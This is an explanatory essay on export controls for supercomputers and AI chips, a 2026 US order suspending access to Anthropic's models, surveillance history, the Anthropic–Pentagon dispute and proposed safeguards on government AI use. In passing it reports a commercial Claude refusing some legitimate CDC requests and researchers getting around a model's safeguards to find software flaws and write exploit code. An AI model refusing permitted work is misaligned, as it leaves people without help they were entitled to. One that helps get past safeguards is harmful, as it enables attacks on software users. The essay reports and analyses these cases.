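Software was harder to get. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on programs that let its processors work together, and without them the hardware was almost useless. But some of the software was free, including a system from the Oak Ridge laboratory that ran one program across many computers. In 1994 NASA engineers linked 16 ordinary PC processors and ran them with free software. Universities everywhere soon copied the design, which was called Beowulf.

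By the end of the 1990s, export limits covered some consumer goods. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a personal computer that the US government classed as a weapon. A year later the PlayStation 2 games console faced export restrictions because of its speed, according to TechCentral.ie's *A new and different arms race* (2016). In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktops to build the third-fastest machine on the TOP500 list for about $5 million.

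A cluster could not always match a supercomputer, because its slow links held back large simulations. A state that needed such simulations could still be worse off without an American machine. That may be why Arzamas-16 wanted one even though it could have bought PCs. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally supplying the laboratory and agreed to pay an $8.5 million fine.

### The case for denial and the case for trade

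Arquilla argued for denial on the grounds that the United States should not make it easier for rivals to build advanced weapons, even if they would eventually manage alone. Refusing to sell would force them to spend money and time on computers. Going by the pace of the limits in the table, the United States might have gained about three years between a 2-billion-operation machine and one fast enough to design the best armour. Three years can matter in a war, but new armour also takes years to test and build.

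The argument for trade was partly about money. Arquilla put the world export market for high-performance computers at $35 billion a year, and American companies had about 80 percent of it. They could spend that income on better machines, whereas a ban would send customers to foreign competitors and encourage rivals to start their own industries. A ban would also have needed help from Japan, the other big supplier, which had not yet approved even the looser American policy.

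Arquilla found few signs that the industry had bought the policy with campaign donations. Computer companies and their trade groups gave $720,000 to candidates in the 1994 congressional elections, compared with $15.5 million from agriculture. He admitted that Clinton might still have hoped the policy would win votes in California.

In the end he favoured a compromise, because he thought a complete ban was impossible. The government would raise the limit each year as technology spread, but keep it at the lowest level it could enforce. It could also sell some machines on condition that American technicians ran them in a locked building and gave the buyer only the results. The 1995 policy allowed for such safeguards but did not require them.

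### Tianhe-2 and its replacements

China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest computer in 2013 with Intel processors. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the military university that built it, and three supercomputing centres, on the Entity List, a register of organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The department believed that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were being used for work on nuclear explosives. It then refused to let Intel ship the chips for an upgrade that would have nearly doubled Tianhe-2's peak speed.

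The refusal delayed the upgrade of Tianhe-2. Its builders replaced Intel's accelerator chips with a Chinese design, and the upgraded version appeared on the TOP500 in June 2018, two to three years later than planned. But the refusal did not keep China from having the world's fastest computer. In June 2016, 14 months after the refusal, another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It used Chinese processors and had a peak speed of about 125 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s), more than twice Tianhe-2's.

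The ban can't have started the TaihuLight project, though people often cite the machine as proof that the ban backfired. Designing a processor and building a computer around it takes years, and another Chinese supercomputer had already used an earlier Sunway chip in 2011. But the ban probably gave Beijing a better reason to keep paying for such projects.

### The chip rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced much broader controls that restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and the equipment for making advanced chips. The department argued that China was using these technologies for weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses.

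American policy had also become more ambitious. That September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Officials could pursue that goal without showing, as the old test required, that a particular military job needed a machine a rival could not get.

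As with earlier limits, manufacturers soon designed products to fit just below the new limits on AI chips. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links on its A100 by a third and sold it in China as the A800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the condition about links. It gave each chip a score, calculated by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it used, and generally required a licence for scores of 4,800 or more. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then made the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has more memory than an H100. The H20 is weak for training but quite good for inference, when a chip often waits for data from memory.

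The US government has since changed its policy several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences to sell the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant them. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case in January 2026. Allowing them is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chips are too dangerous to sell, although the administration could reply that Nvidia's newest chips are much better and still can't be sold to China.

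Controls on the most advanced chips were still in force in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies were finding ways around them.

#### Why these controls work better than the old ones

China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to export controls, since American companies also have far more money to spend. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. He may have wanted to impress readers with what DeepSeek had achieved despite the ban, but his complaint is better evidence that the controls have had an effect than an American official's claim of success.

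The old limits failed because many factories could make a good enough processor. Only a few can make the best AI chips, and those few rely on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, which has never had permission to sell its most advanced model to China. Buyers also need far more chips now. In the early 1990s, a suitcase of processors was enough to build a supercomputer. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 74,000 suitcases, if each held 20 H100s.

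In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips with false paperwork. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 1 percent of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by then. Either the authorities catch very little of the smuggling or the estimate is too high.

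A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software on a distant computer is not an export if the user doesn't receive the software itself. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department restrict this kind of access. The bill was still pending in Congress in late June 2026, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown. Rental is probably more useful to a Chinese chatbot company than to the Chinese army, which would have to run secret work on machines that an American company might own and could switch off.

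By Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's test, several of the military reasons for the 2022 rules look weak. China designed its first hydrogen bomb with much less computing power than a phone has, and a few hundred chips can search the calls of several million people. By the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of more than a million H100s. The controls make more sense if training the best models, or running huge numbers of copies, proves decisive. In 2022 that was mostly a forecast. In hacking tests since then, better models have done things weaker ones cannot, but many of those tasks need little computing power once somebody has trained the model.

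### What LineShine shows

China's LineShine was still the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in November 2026, even though American companies have needed a licence since April 2021 to supply the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, where it stands. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs that centre and the one in Guangzhou that houses Tianhe-2, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

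The 2022 rules defined a supercomputer as a machine with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, within a certain volume. LineShine's peak is 27 times that speed, and its processors, links and system software were designed in China. According to TOP500, it does 52 billion calculations a second per watt, not far below El Capitan's 61 billion. It also beat El Capitan by about a quarter on a second test, which moves more data and is closer to many real scientific programs. The controls have not stopped China from building a computer good enough for advanced weapons simulation.

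LineShine is much weaker evidence of China's AI capacity. On the test that allows less precise arithmetic, it reached 7.92 exaflop/s. An H100 has a peak of about one petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so LineShine's result equals the peak speed of about 8,000 H100s. In practice H100s run below their peak, so matching LineShine might take twice as many, but even 16,000 would have only about 1 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

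The machine's size also gives a rough idea of what Chinese suppliers can deliver. It has 13.8 million cores, with 304 on each processor, so it uses about 45,000 processors. A country that can get that many advanced processors for one project has a substantial chip industry or a very good supplier. An AI data centre as large as the biggest American ones would need many times as many chips, and they would have to be AI chips, which also need special memory that the United States restricts.

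TOP500 (2026) reported no big Chinese system other than LineShine in November. LineShine may not be the only one, because TechSpot notes that China has mostly kept its best machines off the list since 2023. The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

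### From machines to models

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend export controls to AI models. Its "AI diffusion" rule would have limited chip sales to much of the world and restricted exports of the files of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because of the burden on American companies. A year later the Trump administration went further than Biden had, but only against one company.

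Anthropic released two versions of a model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign citizen access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time.

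The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older models on the same tasks and found that many could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including China's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order failed the old test for export controls, because a rival already had the ability that caused the alarm. Anthropic was losing business, so it had a strong reason to play down the danger. But the government had not published its own evidence, and it soon dropped the restriction.

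On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but harmless requests were also refused more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, and computing power to test them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement "a fragile truce".

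Lawyers doubted that the government had the authority to issue the order. The department relied partly on its power to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, especially those of countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered citizens of every country. Mayer Brown points out that the department had apparently never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that calling online access an export contradicted the department's three advisory opinions. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which it had already labelled a supply chain risk.

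The episode shows that a government can cut the whole world off from a closed model within hours, which it could never do with computers that had already been sold. But the order was too blunt to last. It took Fable 5 away from American companies as well as foreign spies, and it did nothing about similar abilities in Chinese models.

#### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies and would ban the export of some of them completely. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, lists core models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve national defence among the technologies it would ban. Companies would need permission to export others, such as designs for certain advanced AI chips, or software that recognises people by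 their voices.

Unlike the American order, the draft would let foreigners keep using models online, in this case Chinese models offered through websites and apps. The controls would apply to a company that put a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, so Beijing wouldn't have to try to recall models that people have already downloaded, which would be impossible.

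China's commerce ministry wants to prevent misuse, including by AI that writes and changes malware by itself. China may also want to keep some advances from competitors. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. But a strict ban would hurt Chinese companies that have won foreign customers with cheap, open models, and the draft offers simpler licences for open-source exports.

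So far the government has let its best-known developers continue. Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day it published the draft rules. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to a social media account linked to state television (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The same account said AI companies could carry on selling "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Public comments closed on 15 November. If the final rules keep these exemptions, they will do little to stop the spread of Chinese models that are already open, but Beijing could use the rules to hold back a future model it considers too valuable or dangerous to share.

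## What restrains those who hold the computing power?

Export controls limit what foreign rivals can get but do little to restrain the governments and companies that already own supercomputers. Those governments and companies answer to courts, legislators and one another. The United States is the best place to test how well these checks work, because it has most of the world's AI chips and has published a great deal about its own abuses.

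### How long abuses stayed secret

In August 1945, American code-breakers asked the three main international telegraph companies for copies of the telegrams they handled. The companies agreed without a court order. The NSA later took over the arrangement, called SHAMROCK, which lasted 30 years. In the 1960s some of the copies began to arrive on magnetic tape, so a computer could pick out every telegram that mentioned a chosen name. By the 1970s analysts were examining about 150,000 telegrams a month.

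Between 1967 and 1973, in a programme called MINARET, the NSA searched its intercepts for the names of about 1,650 Americans whom the FBI, the CIA and other agencies had listed, including opponents of the Vietnam War. The NSA left its own name off the resulting reports. Johnson's internal NSA history calls the operation "disreputable if not outright illegal".

MINARET ended after the attorney general objected in 1973. SHAMROCK ended in May 1975, after Senate investigators had begun asking questions. The Senate had set up the investigating committee that January, under Frank Church of Idaho, after the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. Church did not know that he had been one of MINARET's targets, and the public learned this only in 2013.

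The committee's work led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The act required agencies to get an order from a special court, which meets in secret, to eavesdrop on people in the United States for intelligence purposes. Congress also created permanent committees to oversee the spy agencies.

These overseers did not stop the NSA from collecting most Americans' phone records after 2001. The programme ran without the court's approval until 2006. In early 2009 the government admitted to the court that NSA software had been comparing each day's records with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the legal standard. The public could not read about this until September 2013.

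Secrecy also kept ordinary courts from ruling. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages. Four months later, a file leaked by Edward Snowden revealed a secret order to the phone company Verizon. The ACLU could sue because it was a Verizon customer. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme was unlawful, because Congress had let the government collect records relevant to an investigation, which could not mean everybody's records.

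| Practice | Began | Public learned | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 years | Senate investigation and press reports |
| MINARET | 1967 | 1975 | 8 years | Senate hearing |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013 | 12 years | Snowden's leak, after partial press reports in 2006 |
| Improper FBI searches of NSA data | 2020 | 2023 | About 3 years | Government audits, described in a court opinion |

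In the last case, the FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches in 2020 and early 2021. It looked up people arrested at racial justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This delay was the shortest, probably because auditors could check a record of each search instead of waiting for a leak. But the table includes only abuses that came out, so the true average delay may be longer.

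### Section 702 in late 2026

The FBI was searching data that the NSA had collected under Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance act in 2008. Section 702 lets the NSA obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each person, under rules that the secret court approves once a year. The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners this way each year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). If one of these foreigners writes to an American, the agencies get that message too, and the FBI can then search the data for the American's name.

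Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it does so. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected this in a 212–212 tie, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. In April 2026 a bipartisan group held out for a warrant rule and agreed to extend Section 702 by only ten days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supports the rule. Section 702 expired in June.

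The expiry had little immediate effect because existing court orders let the collection continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Democratic support for the law had collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgages, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. But by November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress took over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

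Congress can take a surveillance power away, but in this case the agencies keep using it for nine months afterwards. That is too slow to stop an abuse in progress. The deadline still has some value because the government has to argue for the power again, and may have to accept a warrant rule to keep it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

SHAMROCK depended on companies agreeing to cooperate. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

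American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The contract terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would kill without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei, the company's head, argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing.

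On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both a danger and essential.

Amodei refused. On the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even outside defence work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

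#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked parts of the government's action in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law on supply chain risks concerns adversaries who might sabotage a military system. The government's case that Anthropic was such an adversary rested entirely on a four-page memo, and government lawyers had since abandoned the memo's main claim, that the company could tamper with Claude after delivery.

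The appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more willing to trust the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. It weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

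The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had Mythos Preview, but the agency that protects civilian government networks did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence explaining why it would work so closely with a supposed saboteur.

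#### The government's case

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Amodei's successor might have other views about which wars are acceptable. An army that buys from ten suppliers could also end up with ten sets of rules. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer should not have to make that call during a missile attack.

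In June Trump turned this position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows. They can make exceptions for up to a year, but they report these to two of the president's advisers, not to Congress.

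The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service". This ban restrains officials who would otherwise break the law, but it adds little where the law is permissive. American agencies are already allowed to buy personal data in bulk, and no American law bans autonomous weapons outright. The Pentagon's own directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and the memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update that directive.

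Officials may also be wrong about what is lawful. The government and the secret court treated the phone-records programme as lawful for seven years before the public could challenge it. So while Hegseth is right that elected officials should set the rules, that is a better argument for Congress to vote on the two disputed uses than for the Pentagon to decide alone. It also doesn't justify the punishment, because, as Judge Lin accepted, the Pentagon could simply buy its AI from somebody else.

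#### How much can a supplier stop?

Other companies were ready to supply the Pentagon. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with it. The published terms allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". The weapons clause does have a gap, because the Pentagon can change its own policy.

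Anthropic had little power to enforce its limits. It could not see the military's requests to Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. If officers had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak. Microsoft had more control over Israel's Unit 8200, because the unit's files were on Microsoft's servers.

A supplier's refusal has more effect when other suppliers also refuse. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but they did so only in a personal capacity, and their employers still sold to the Pentagon.

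In China, companies have much less room to refuse government demands. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal says companies' interests do not always match the state's, but the Communist Party is clearly in command. He counts this stability as an advantage in the competition over AI, but it also leaves one fewer restraint on the state's power.

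### The NSA as tester and user

Governments also restrain companies. The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the NSA a leading part in this. Three agencies, including the NSA, develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

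Trump refused to sign an earlier draft, which had set 90 days, because he thought it might slow American companies down, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can turn down the testing programme but not the label. The company may never see the test results behind the label, because the agencies share them only "as appropriate".

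The system may be less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He names neither the models nor his sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials gave orders or companies took advice. The reported pause in cryptography research at the administration's request would fit his account.

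The agency also wants to use the models it tests. "We want access to all the models," said Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The article cites a New York Times report that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test American military networks, and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

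A model that hacks well is both a danger for the NSA to assess and a tool it wants. The agency might recommend holding such a model back because criminals would misuse it, which would also prolong the agency's own head start. It might exaggerate a danger to keep a model out of foreign hands, or play one down to keep a useful supplier in business. None of this requires bad faith, because people who spend their days breaking into foreign networks may care more about that work than about a small company's unpatched servers.

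The NSA has a similar conflict over software flaws, which it can report so they can be fixed or keep for spying. In 2015 it said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. In 2013, President Obama's review group had advised moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. Obama did not move it, and in 2016 the NSA merged it more closely with the spying side.

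VandeHei's defense of the arrangement, that no other federal agency has the skills to test the best models, is doubtful. The Commerce Department's CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the spring of 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to the Miami Herald. But Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) noted in May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were already at odds over who should do the testing.

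After the June order, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Any such ban was incomplete, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But if the NSA's results are secret and CAISI publishes less, outsiders will have less evidence of whether the NSA judges fairly.

Congress solved a similar problem in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, so Congress split the commission and gave regulation to a new body. Congress could do the same here by giving the final decision to a civilian tester and letting the NSA advise.

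Congress could also use its control over money. Trump's June memorandum calls for new high-security AI computing centres, if Congress funds them. The public cannot follow the spending, because the NSA's budget is secret. Even the members of Congress who see the budget may struggle to tell money for testing from money for spying, because the same chips and staff can do both.

The testing programme also has a gap for open-weight models, which the White House told developers it would not cover, Defense One reports. Leaving them out makes some sense, since the government cannot recall a model once anyone can download it, but a test before release would still warn defenders.

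### Proposed safeguards

#### Records of government AI use

Software could record each request to a government AI system, with the user's name and the stated reason. It could also add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone changed or deleted an entry, the later codes would no longer match. If an outside body, such as a court, kept its own copy of the latest code, an agency could not rewrite the whole record unnoticed.

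The FBI's experience shows that keeping records of searches can change how staff behave. After audits exposed the misuse, the bureau made staff opt in to searching Section 702 data and explain their reasons. Its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. The new rules don't explain all of this drop, because a single hacking investigation accounted for nearly 2 million of the 2021 searches.

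A record is useful only if someone independent reads it. The government's version of Claude gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Kosiba promises that people will "double-, triple-check" the NSA's use of AI for compliance with the law, but those people would work for the agency. The June memorandum calls for a policy on reporting AI use in national security, and the policy's value will depend largely on whether courts and Congress get the reports.

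#### Several parties' consent

Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, and a similar rule could cover the most sensitive uses of AI. Encryption can enforce it. Suppose the key to a database of phone calls is the number 7. An engineer draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, so its height is 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. A minister, a judge and a parliamentary inspector each get one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One point alone doesn't help, because lines with any starting height could pass through it. (Real systems use huge numbers and remainders, so that a single share gives nothing away.)

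Requiring several keyholders to consent stops a lone official, but not a group that always agrees. By the end of 2012, the secret US surveillance court had approved about 34,000 requests and refused 11. It sends some back for changes, so its approval is not quite automatic. Joint consent would be a stronger restraint if a different party chose each keyholder. It also fails once somebody copies the unlocked data. Nuclear launches require two officers to act together, but a president can order a launch alone, since the officers only carry out the order.

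#### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The central fear is that a ruler might no longer need anyone's cooperation if AI replaces soldiers and officials. Tom Davidson and his co-authors suggest that developers could guard against coups by training the AI to refuse what a decent soldier would refuse.

But the model would have to recognise an unlawful order to refuse it. A planner could ask it for a list of addresses, then for a bus timetable, and never mention that the buses were for mass arrests. The model would also refuse some legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix this.

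In the Washington ruling, Katsas accepted that the Pentagon could exclude a company because it might build unwanted refusals into its model. Armies are unlikely to buy an AI that might disobey them unless the law requires them to. A legislature could list the orders an AI must refuse and have independent testers check every new version. Even then, a government with an open-weight model could retrain it to obey.

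#### International inspection of data centres

Inspectors could check whether a country was secretly training a dangerous model. Under a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The chips' owner would have to explain how each model was made, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see if the results matched the snapshots.

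Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden project. If inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they miss every chip used for the project is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. This assumes that the owner cannot move the work once the inspectors arrive, and that the data centre is on their list.

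The politics is harder than the mathematics, because a snapshot could reveal valuable secrets and each side would have to trust the equipment that examined it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Inspection would work best against very large training projects, which are hard to hide. It would do little to protect people from surveillance, which needs so few chips that they could fit in an ordinary office building.
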